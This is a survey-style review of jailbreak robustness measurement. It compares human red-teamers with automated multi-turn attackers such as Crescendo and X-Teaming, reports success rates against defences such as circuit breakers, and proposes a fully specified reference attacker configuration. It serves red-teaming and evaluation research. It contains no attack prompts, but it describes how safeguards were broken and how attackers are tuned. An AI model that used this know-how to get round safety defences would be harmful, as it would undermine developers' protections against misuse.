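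| Reproducing a conclusion | Makes new runs, ideally with new goals, and checks whether the claim still holds | The outcome for each goal and run, budgets, stopping rules, model versions, dates and service errors |

Testers can realistically repeat a run exactly on models they operate privately, but not on most hosted ones. Exact repetition helps find bugs, but it gives no new information about how much results vary by chance.

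Repeating parts of a saved conversation can separate the sources of variation. Scoring the same replies several times shows how much the judge's scores vary. Resending the attacker's saved messages adds variation from the target, and rerunning the whole conversation adds variation from the attacker. The separation is only approximate for an adaptive attacker, because its saved messages may not fit the target's new replies.

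Most readers care more about whether repeated runs support the same conclusion than whether they produce the same transcript. The three *AMT-X* runs all support the claim that the attacker fully succeeds at least two thirds of the time, but they do not support the claim that its final phase helps. Noumi and colleagues suggest comparing which findings two runs produce as well as how many, by dividing the number of findings they share by the number of distinct findings across both. If two runs each succeed on 50 of 100 goals and share 40, the overlap is 40 out of 60, or 67%, although their success rates are identical. Rebuilding an attacker from its published description, as several groups have done with Crescendo, is a harder test because the design may change as well.

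Erdem could correct the mistake about Claude's refusals because the logs included the full text and timing of every response. Dates and version names would not have exposed the mistake. If the program had saved only the label "refused", the 91 service errors would still look like safety behaviour.

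## Human red-teamers compared with automated attackers

Automated attackers are cheaper than human red-teamers, but they can replace them only if targets that resist the automated attacker also resist people. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that such targets often do not resist people.

Researchers at Scale AI had experienced red-teamers attack four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. For each of 240 HarmBench goals, one person had up to 30 minutes and any number of turns. If that person got only part of a harmful answer, a second person started from scratch. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried. A success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the conversation as harmful.

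The six automated attacks, which included PAIR and GCG, were all single-turn. The table gives the share of goals achieved.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The paper's headline claim is that people had attack success rates above 70% against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. This fairly describes LAT and CYGNET, but people reached only 51.7% against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks.

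More importantly for measurement, CYGNET looked more robust than RR under automated attack, yet people broke it more often. The ranking reversed even though the two defences are closely related. Both rely on "circuit breaking", which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Someone choosing between them based on the automated results would have picked the one that people found easier to break.

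The human and automated results for CYGNET may not be directly comparable, because Li and colleagues took the automated results from the CYGNET developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt. The comparison is cleaner for RR and LAT. The six automated attacks together achieved 20 goals against RR and 24 against LAT, a trivial difference, while human red-teamers achieved 124 against RR and 181 against LAT.

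Practice may explain part of these gaps. In a survey after the tests, red-teamers who attacked CYGNET and LAT compared them with earlier defences, and their comments suggest that the team attacked RR before either. They described trying tactics that had worked before and dropping those that no longer worked. RR may therefore have faced a less practised team. The team's membership also changed between defences.

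### What the 2024 comparison left unequal

The human red-teamers could hold conversations, while the automated attacks could not, and about 92% of the humans' successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues did not test people limited to a single message or an automated attacker with several turns. They left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available. The results therefore cannot show how much of the humans' lead came from skill and how much from the extra turns.

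The human and automated budgets were also in different units. Up to three people could spend 30 minutes each on a goal, with no limit on messages, while the automated attacks ran for their default number of steps. People could choose among three temperatures and go back to an earlier point in the conversation, but two of the automated attacks had full access to the target's internal workings, which no human attacker had.

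The scoring was slightly stricter for people, so the human success rates are, if anything, a little low. A human attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful, and GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the attacks that reviewers had passed. An automated attack needed only GPT-4o and one reviewer to agree.

Li and colleagues' results show that a low automated ASR was poor evidence of robustness to people, though they say the results are not a one-to-one comparison and do not show that people are better attackers in general. They released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, to researchers who apply for access, after removing the target's replies and some sensitive material.

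### Three answers from one competition

In research on image classifiers, simple algorithms find errors far more effectively than people can. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language models are different, and that human experts still often succeed where automated attacks fail. They tested this with a prompt-injection competition in which over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes by planting text for AI agents to read. They compared the participants with an automated search attack, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts using a score and the target's output. Neither the participants nor the automated attack held a conversation with the target.

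People and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common.

| Who counts as the attacker | Scenarios achieved |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| The best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| The search attack, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than the search attack |

Human red-teamers easily beat the search attack as a group. The best individual beats it by only about two scenarios, a margin that could easily be chance, and the search attack beats two of the three individuals who completed the set.

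Pooling participants' results gives the crowd a very large number of queries. Nasr and colleagues plot success against the number of queries, but they count a scenario as achieved if any participant succeeded within that number. If 200 people each made 50 submissions, the crowd would have 10,000 tries, compared with 800 for the search attack. The search attack also had no restarts, and Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

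They give two more reasons why the comparison is hard. Participants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted attempts with a script, so an average over everyone understates what a skilled attacker can do. A person may also think for ten minutes before writing one message, while a program can send hundreds in that time, so counting attempts makes the program look inefficient even if it finishes sooner.

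The success rate per submission shows how misleading such an average can be. Against defended models, it ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%, depending on the model and the defence, but the crowd eventually beat every challenge. The prizes probably lowered these rates because they rewarded the shortest successful text, which gave people a reason to keep testing shorter versions after they had succeeded.

Some of these rates clearly don't measure the target's robustness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard screened the text, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that blocks suspicious text should not make attacks easier, so the difference more likely comes from who made the submissions, how much they had practised, and when they stopped.

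Nasr and colleagues also revisited the method behind RR and CYGNET, training an attacker against it with reinforcement learning. They reported success on 100% of their HarmBench goals, well above what people had managed in 2024. Much of the human lead that year evidently came from weak automated attacks. But the new attacker had the advantage of a description of the defence and 32 sessions of five tries at each goal. Its score also drew on the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words, which a person using a chat interface cannot see.

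### When users choose whether to automate

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite conclusion using a much larger set of attacks. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to extract a hidden string from a language model or otherwise break its rules. Users who automated their attacks on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. All the authors work at Dreadnode, which built Crucible.

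"Automated" here covers any scripted attack, even one that only tries many variations of a message, so the attacker need not be a language model. It also includes 187 cases, more than half of the 347 automated ones, in which a user combined scripts with manual work. Purely automated cases succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed cases 63.1%. This difference does not show that human involvement lowers the success rate, because users may have turned to scripts after failing by hand.

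Automated sessions also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. Across all users, about 2% of attempts succeeded. The study therefore compares a large search with a small one. It shows that automation makes it easy to keep trying, but not that an automated message is better than one written by a person.

Users chose whether to automate, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Those who could write a script were probably more skilled and more committed than the casual visitors, and 41.1% of all users never solved anything, which would exaggerate automation's advantage. Users also had more reason to automate hard challenges, which would tend to hide that advantage. Comparing users within each challenge largely removes this second bias, and automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. However, some of these comparisons include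 only a handful of automated users, and none controls for skill.

People did better on speed. Successful attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. (The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, but the two medians give a ratio of 7.7.) Mulla and colleagues point out that the gap is partly due to selection, because people don't usually write scripts for challenges they can solve in two minutes. The way they sorted sessions adds to the effect, since the first step labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated.

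Whether manual or automated attacks look faster can also depend on the choice of average. On one challenge, the median time to success was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, while the mean was 321 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation. The clock ran from a user's first attempt to their success, including time away from the website, so a few people who returned much later could raise the mean substantially.

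Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and use scripts to explore variations. This seems sensible. In one of their examples, a user obtained the hidden string in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle, which a script testing small variations would be unlikely to try. An attacker model might find this approach, but the study did not compare people with attacker models.

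### Will people become less effective?

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teaming will become less effective as targets improve. They apply their capability-gap formula to human red-teamers, treating them as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. The predicted success rate falls as future targets approach and pass that score.

The human score of 0.898 was assumed rather than measured by testing red-teamers. It seems high for an individual, because few people know all the subjects in the exam. The forecast is also very sensitive to this score. Against a target that scores 0.85, the formula gives a person a 13% chance of success at 0.75, 49% at 0.898, and 79% at 0.95.

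The forecast depends just as much on the intercept. It uses the median line's intercept of −0.79, but the median intercept among the individual fits is 1.23 when the four unusually robust Llama models are excluded. With an intercept of 1.23 and the same slope, the prediction for a person at 0.898 against a target at 0.85 rises from 49% to 88%. Both intercepts predict a decline, but at different times.

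The 2024 study by Li and colleagues allows a rough check. The line fitted to the ordinary Llama 3 8B predicts that a person scoring 0.898 would succeed on about 80% of goals. The study's red-teamers attacked hardened versions of the model and succeeded on 52% to 88%, depending on the defence. The prediction falls within that range, although the hardened versions should have been harder to attack than the ordinary model. We cannot tell from one old, fairly weak target whether the line holds for targets that score higher than people.

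A deeper problem with the forecast is that people's capability is not fixed. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a person who discovers a weakness on one goal can use it on the next, while their automated attacks treated each goal separately. One red-teamer in the 2024 study also had another language model write material for the attack, and such help improves with each generation of models. The forecast is therefore more convincing for an unaided person than for a professional team.

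### Expert hours since 2025

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort, for certain kinds of malicious request, between two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this increase as from minutes to several hours for a "universal" jailbreak, and adds that every system tested remained vulnerable.

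This gives some support to the forecast that people will find red-teaming harder, but the cause appears to be investment in safeguards more than general capability. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports improvement only for the kinds of misuse that companies have chosen to defend against. Other requests still took about ten minutes to jailbreak. Times for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across providers.

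The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours in 2026 to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. It also describes the team attacking another system with a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated questions. "Expert hours" are therefore hours that skilled people spend working with automated tools. As the tools improve, experts achieve more per hour, so a model that takes six hours to break in 2026 may be considerably more robust than one that took six hours in 2024.

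Automated attacks can also succeed where people have mostly failed. In 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that a fully automated attack had broken Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against which human red-teamers had achieved only one full success in over 3,700 hours.

The time to a first success varies widely by chance. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, and a team measures one time for each of two equally robust models, one time will be at least 40 times as long as the other in about 5% of comparisons. Times for expert searches probably vary less than this, and the institute may have averaged several, but a single time for each model would be weak evidence for anything except a very large difference.

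Measurements of attack time also need to include failures. In the 2024 study, a successful attack took an average of 13.9 minutes against RR and 17.3 minutes against LAT, although people succeeded much less often against RR. These averages leave out every goal on which the red-teamers ran out of time. A tester could treat those goals as censored and report a discovery curve over hours, as others have done over turns and attempts.

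None of these figures comes from a test in which people and a current attacker model pursued the same goals against the same target, so they cannot show whether an attacker such as GPT-Red is now better than a human expert, or whether it finds the same weaknesses.

### Terms of a fair comparison

Both sides should attack the same goals, drawn at random from a list that neither has practised on. Because people carry discoveries from one goal to another, the tester should either give the automated attacker a memory that lasts across goals or give each person only a few goals. Random assignment would also prevent the self-selection in the Crucible data. If the goals need specialist knowledge, the human red-teamers should have it. Li and colleagues' red-teamers did worst on technical biology questions, despite having more time for them, and few had any training in the subject.

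Human red-teamers and automated attackers should also get the same interface, system prompt and temperature settings, the same information about the defence, and the same permission to delete exchanges or start again. The judges should not know whether a human or an automated attacker produced a conversation.

The budget is harder to match, because each unit favours one side or the other. The conversations that Li and colleagues released average 5.4 prompts, so matching on turns would give an automated attacker about five messages per goal, while matching on cost would give it far more. Against LAT, the red-teamers must have spent about 82 hours if each failed goal took one full 30-minute attempt. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that is about $17 per goal, enough for 1,700 calls to a target that costs one cent per call. Cost seems the best unit for judging what a real attacker could afford,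 while elapsed time matters more if the provider is likely to notice the attack and respond.

Human tests can also be compared with automated ones by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its automated tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. At the same assumed wage, that sum would pay for 280 hours of human work. Giving a team those hours on the same requests would show whether people can find a universal jailbreak for less money.

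The tester also has to decide which attackers to compare. An average person should be compared with an average run of the automated attacker, and a crowd with the same number of independent runs, pooled in the same way. The best person should be compared with the best automated attacker, but the tester should select both on one set of goals and compare them on another, because otherwise luck inflates the selected attackers' scores. If ten equally skilled people each had a 50% chance of success on each of 29 scenarios, the highest scorer would be expected to succeed on about 64% of them.

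For a developer worried about determined misuse, the best attacker's results are the relevant ones, whether that attacker is human or automated, because one capable person can publish a method for others to copy. The average across attackers is more useful for estimating how often ordinary users would succeed without a published method.

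## Fixed attacker configurations for comparing studies

Researchers can run an automated attacker unchanged on a new model, which they can't do with a human red team from 2024. Several studies could therefore use the same attacker and compare their results directly. They would need a reference configuration, an attacker agent specified fully enough for other researchers to run exactly the same thing. At present, researchers more often share only an attacker's name, so readers may learn little about what was run.

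### One name, several attackers

The table compares five studies that used Crescendo, a name that can cover many different attacker configurations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) and *PsychoPass* both ran it through PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated red teaming. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027), released in August 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, used it to test unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model.

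| Study | Source of the messages | Limits per attack | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ten rounds, ten backtracks | A GPT-4 judge's verdict, reviewed by a secondary judge |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | An attacker model run by PyRIT | Ten turns, ten backtracks | A judge model's verdict, based on written criteria |
| *PsychoPass* | Llama-3.1-8B, run by PyRIT | Eight turns, two backtracks | A score above 0.8 from gpt-oss-120b |
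| Diamant and colleagues | A bank of prepared messages | Five turns, two substituted messages | The right answer to a multiple-choice question |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B | Five turns, with 10, 20 or 50 exchanges in total | A GPT-4o judge's verdict, or agreement among three |

The version in the unlearning study differs most from the original. It takes four messages from the bank, swaps up to two of them depending on how the target responds, and ends with the test question. Because each question has four possible answers, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still guess correctly, and so be counted as failing, about 25% of the time. Most of the unlearned models stayed close to that level, but one went from 26.6% to 54.1% on biology questions. These results are useful evidence about unlearning but provide very little about how often Crescendo gets a model to write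 something harmful.

Studies can count similar limits differently. A refused question uses up a turn in the original algorithm but not in MT-JailBench. *PsychoPass* allows two backtracks per attack, while the smallest MT-JailBench budget allows three retries per turn. The number of runs also varies, from one per goal in MT-JailBench's main tests to 20 in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study.

These choices seem to affect measured success rates a great deal. In *PsychoPass*, PyRIT's Crescendo succeeded in 69% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. When Dou and Yang ran it against the same model, it succeeded on 87.5% of goals. The two tests used different goals, judges, turn limits and target temperatures, and the results don't show which of these differences caused the gap.

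A study that names only PyRIT as its toolkit leaves the configuration unclear, because users can change many of the settings. Microsoft's reference page *pyrit.executor.attack.CrescendoAttack* gives defaults of ten turns and ten backtracks, but the worked example in Microsoft's *crescendo attack* uses seven and four. In an older version, Microsoft set the default success threshold at 0.7, lower than the one in *PsychoPass*. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo* shows that, by default, the model that writes the attacks is also used to detect refusals by the target. Changing the attacker model would then change the refusal judge as well, and a tester could mistake the judge's effect for the attacker's.

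Other toolkits have their own stopping rules. In LangWatch's *red teaming* guide, an attack stops early only after two consecutive replies score at least 9 out of 10. Strands Agents uses one threshold to stop the attack and another, 0.3 by default, to decide whether it succeeded. It also reduces any turn limit above 50 to 50 without warning, so a researcher could report a limit that the program never applied.

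### Two rankings of the same attacks

MT-JailBench shows how a common configuration can change results. Zhang and colleagues also combined their smaller budget of ten exchanges with a requirement that three judges agree. The table compares the share of 159 goals that each attack achieved against GPT-4o under this configuration and under the attack's original budget and judge.

| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Common budget, three judges |
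|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Chain of Attack leads the first ranking, and Crescendo leads the second. Separate experiments on the budget and the judges showed that both contribute to this change.

In the second ranking, Crescendo leads Chain of Attack by 36 goals, far more than chance would explain, but it leads X-Teaming by only 12, which could be chance. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming comes first with 25.2% to Crescendo's 18.3%, but that difference could also be chance. It therefore seems safest to say that these two attacks did best under this configuration, without ranking one above the other.

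The common configuration also favors some attacks over others. A limit of ten exchanges suits Crescendo, which rarely needs more, and hurts attacks that rely on restarts. With 50 exchanges and the same three judges, X-Teaming led Crescendo on GPT-4o by 72.6% to 64.8%. An evaluator who saw these results before setting the budget could pick the one that made a preferred attack win. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask evaluators to specify attempt budgets in advance, and the rest of a reference configuration should be specified in advance too.

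### What shared software can fix

MT-JailBench does more than PyRIT to make attacks comparable. Each attack supplies only its own modules, while the framework calls the target, keeps the conversation history and counts the exchanges, so most attacks are recorded and counted in the same way. The framework can also place a defence before or after the target. A researcher can therefore add a new attack or defence without rewriting all the surrounding code.

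AJAR standardises less. Its Auditor controls what the target sees, but each attack keeps its own search method and instructions for judging success. Dou and Yang therefore warn against using their results to rank the three attacks. They also count a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 as a success, whereas the original X-Teaming required a 5.

AJAR's Crescendo succeeded on 91.0% of 200 goals, and PyRIT's succeeded on 87.5% of the same goals with the same turn limit. If the two were equally good and had attacked separate sets of 200 goals, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Comparing them goal by goal doesn't make the difference any clearer. AJAR alone succeeded on 22 goals and PyRIT alone on 15, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time under the same assumption of equal performance.

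The evidence that AJAR succeeds sooner is better. Of the 160 goals that both achieved, AJAR took fewer turns on 72 and PyRIT on 46. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Final success rates don't measure this difference, which might matter to a tester who pays for every call.

AJAR succeeded on 22 of the 25 goals that PyRIT missed, and PyRIT succeeded on 15 of the 18 that AJAR missed. Both programs missed three goals, close to the two or so expected if their failures were independent. Most failures therefore look like bad luck on a particular run rather than evidence that Crescendo cannot achieve those goals. A second run of either program might have succeeded on most of the goals it missed, which is a reason to repeat both before concluding that one implementation is better.

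### A live attacker or a fixed set of conversations

A tester can avoid much of this by saving conversations and sending the same messages to every target. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent collection, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals.

To build it, they fine-tuned several models to write attack conversations, then tried each conversation on several targets with several judges. They kept the conversations that succeeded reliably, rewrote those whose results varied across targets or judges, and discarded the rest. They then retrained the attacker models on the successful conversations and repeated the process.

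A fixed set needs no attacker model during the test, so results can't vary because the attacker refuses, drifts or changes version. MultiBreak is also large enough to detect small differences. Even if all the conversations about a goal had the same outcome, its margin of error would be about two percentage points, compared with about eight for a live attacker on 159 goals.

Fixing the messages doesn't make the measurement reliable, because the target's replies still vary and the judge may be inaccurate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the share of conversations that succeeded according to Llama Guard rose from 74.8% with one try to 88.4% with up to ten. The messages were the same each time, so the rise came from variation in the target's replies and perhaps in the judge's verdicts. Against a small DeepSeek model, the success rate with one try was 83.3% according to Llama Guard but 26.6% according to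 GPT-4o-mini. In a human check of that model's replies, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones, while a GPT judge agreed with people only 13% of the time.

The bigger limitation is that a script cannot adapt to the target's replies. In the medical chatbot test, a frozen script drew considerably fewer unsafe replies than the live attacker. MultiBreak's scripts may be stronger than that one, but they record what worked on earlier models. A new model could do well because it is robust, because the scripts miss its weaknesses, or because its developer trained it on the published conversations.

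Fixed conversations seem best for checking whether an update has changed a target, since the test stays the same and can detect small changes. A live attacker is better for estimating how a target would hold up against someone who adapts, despite the extra noise. A study can use both, because running the fixed conversations takes relatively little computing.

### What published comparisons specify

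A developer that compares a new model with its previous one only needs to keep its attacker unchanged. Comparisons between companies are harder, because the companies would have to share an attacker or publish enough detail for others to rebuild it. Ulurmak and Kurban found no common safety protocol in the sources they reviewed for ten frontier models. Organisations used different threat models, attempt budgets, judges and reporting conventions.

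Outside evaluators can run the same test on models from different companies. At Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies this way. Their May 2026 report, *Proprietary Problems*, covers 6,986 multi-turn attacks and gives results for five families of strategy, including Crescendo and role-play. It states that the tests left out system prompts, content filters and other parts of a finished product.

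The methods section does not specify the attacker model, the turn limit or the stopping rule. It defines success by the labels already in Cisco's dataset, and places the mix of automated and human labelling outside the report's scope. Another laboratory could not rebuild the attacker from this description. The comparison between the 15 models may still be sound if Cisco used the same attacker and labelling method for all of them.

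Comparisons between studies also depend on the denominator of the success rate. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of 4.8 each, and the success rate is the share of *attacks* that succeeded, which was 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. If every conversation had the same number of attacks, the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about 16% to 78%, depending on whether the successes were concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many. A study that reports this share could therefore give a much higher figure for the same replies.

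Small differences in Cisco's ranking deserve little weight. Six models had attack success rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, but with about 466 attacks per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three points, or more if attacks in the same conversation tend to have the same outcome.

Large differences between targets may remain when the attacker changes. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues also tested four of Cisco's targets, using Crescendo and CrescendoX.

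| Target | Crescendo | CrescendoX | Conley and Chang, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 63.5% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 49.7% | 81.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 24.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 18.2% | 13.5% |

In all three tests, the Claude models are much harder to attack than Gemini and Grok, but which of those two is easier varies between tests. The absolute rates also differ, by a factor of more than two for Sonnet. Studies with different attackers can evidently support a broad conclusion when the gap between targets is large. A shared attacker configuration matters most for close comparisons between targets and for the rates themselves.

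Official standards do not yet supply a fixed attacker configuration, according to Conley and Chang. They report that NIST's AI risk framework and the robustness requirements in the EU's AI Act call for adversarial or robustness testing, but don't specify whether the tests should use single messages or conversations. They want developers to publish results for each family of attack strategies with every release. This would be useful, but a label such as "Crescendo" would still leave most of the attacker's configuration unspecified.

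### A full specification

The following fields would let another laboratory run the same test.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning mode, tools and filters |
| Goals | The list and its version, the subset used and the rule for choosing it |
| Attacker model | Exact version or weights, temperature, any fine-tuning and the limit on message length |
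| Instructions | The complete text that the attacker model receives, including examples and strategies |
| Memory | Which exchanges the target still sees after a refusal, and what the attacker remembers |
| Budget | Limits on turns, retries, restarts and total target calls, and whether deleted exchanges count |
| Stopping rule | The in-loop judge, its instructions and threshold, and any limit on consecutive refusals |
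| Final judge | The model, instructions and threshold, the replies it scores, and its error rates |
| Runs | The number per goal, and whether the result is an average or an any-of-K rate |
| Failures | The treatment of attacker refusals, service errors and replies that the judge could not score |
| Software | The code version, changes to default settings, and the dates of the test |

The target's settings can also change the success rate, but they are easy to overlook because they are not part of the attacker. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. When Dou and Yang gave their target simulated tools, Crescendo's success rate fell from 91.0% to 78.0%. It failed on 37 goals it had achieved without the tools and achieved 11 it had missed. Reporting only the target model's name would hide both effects.

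Software defaults belong in the record because they can change between versions. "PyRIT with default settings" may not mean the same thing a year later. The tester should save the values the program actually used, which would also reveal any limits it had lowered without warning.

Zhang and colleagues' configuration with the smaller budget comes closest to a usable reference. The budget is simple to state, the attacker model, Qwen-2.5-32B, has public weights, and they have released their code and the judges' instructions. The main weakness is that all three judges run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts and can change or withdraw. An open judge would last longer, but someone would first have to compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of replies from each target.

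### Keeping a fixed attacker useful

A fixed attacker becomes less informative as targets improve. X-Teaming succeeded on one of 159 goals against Claude Haiku 4.5 in MT-JailBench, so it could hardly detect an improvement in Haiku's successor. Its results would also understate the risk from people with newer attackers, since the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's capability.

Developers can also train against a published attacker, either deliberately or because its conversations end up in their training data. OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red shows how much such training can lower that attacker's success rate, but a lower rate doesn't prove that the model is equally robust to other attackers. Keeping the attacker secret would make it harder to train against, but would also stop other researchers from checking or using it. An independent evaluator could publish most of the configuration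 and keep some goals and instructions private.

If the attacker model is hosted, its provider can withdraw it and make the configuration impossible to run. This is a strong reason to use a model with open weights, which researchers can store. The best open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but this is acceptable for a reference configuration because its main purpose is to be the same in every study.

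With a panel of several attackers, results would depend less on any one of them. Crescendo still succeeded on 21.4% of goals against Haiku when X-Teaming had almost stopped working, so a panel with both could still detect an improvement in robustness. A developer would also find it harder to train against several different attackers than against one. Testers should report each attacker's result separately, because an average could hide a serious weakness that only one attacker finds.

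Studies that pool the panel's successes need to control for the extra tries, just as they would when pooling variants of one attack. AJAR and PyRIT together succeeded on 197 of 200 goals (98.5%), although both ran Crescendo.

When a new version of the attacker replaces an old one, testers can run both on the same targets for a while to see how their results relate, but these overlap runs do not provide a simple conversion. Suppose Crescendo were version 1 of a reference attacker and CrescendoX version 2. Across Zhang and colleagues' 21 targets, CrescendoX's success rate was on average 15.6 points higher than Crescendo's, but the change ranged from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 37.1. Adding the average to an old result would have underestimated the new one by about 22 points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and overestimated it by about 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

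Overlap runs should therefore include every target needed for later comparisons, and testers should do them while the old targets are still available. If a target is no longer available, testers can compare its old score only with scores from the same version of the attacker.

To measure what the best current attacker could do, a tester needs a separate attack that uses the strongest available model, any strategy that works and as much budget as the threat justifies, because neither a panel nor versioning measures this. This attack can change with every test, so its results should not form a trend line. If the fixed attacker's success rate falls sharply on a new target while the strongest attack succeeds as often as before, the new target may have improved only against familiar attacks. The strongest attack may also have improved since the old target was tested, so the tester should run the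 latest version of that attack against the old target too.
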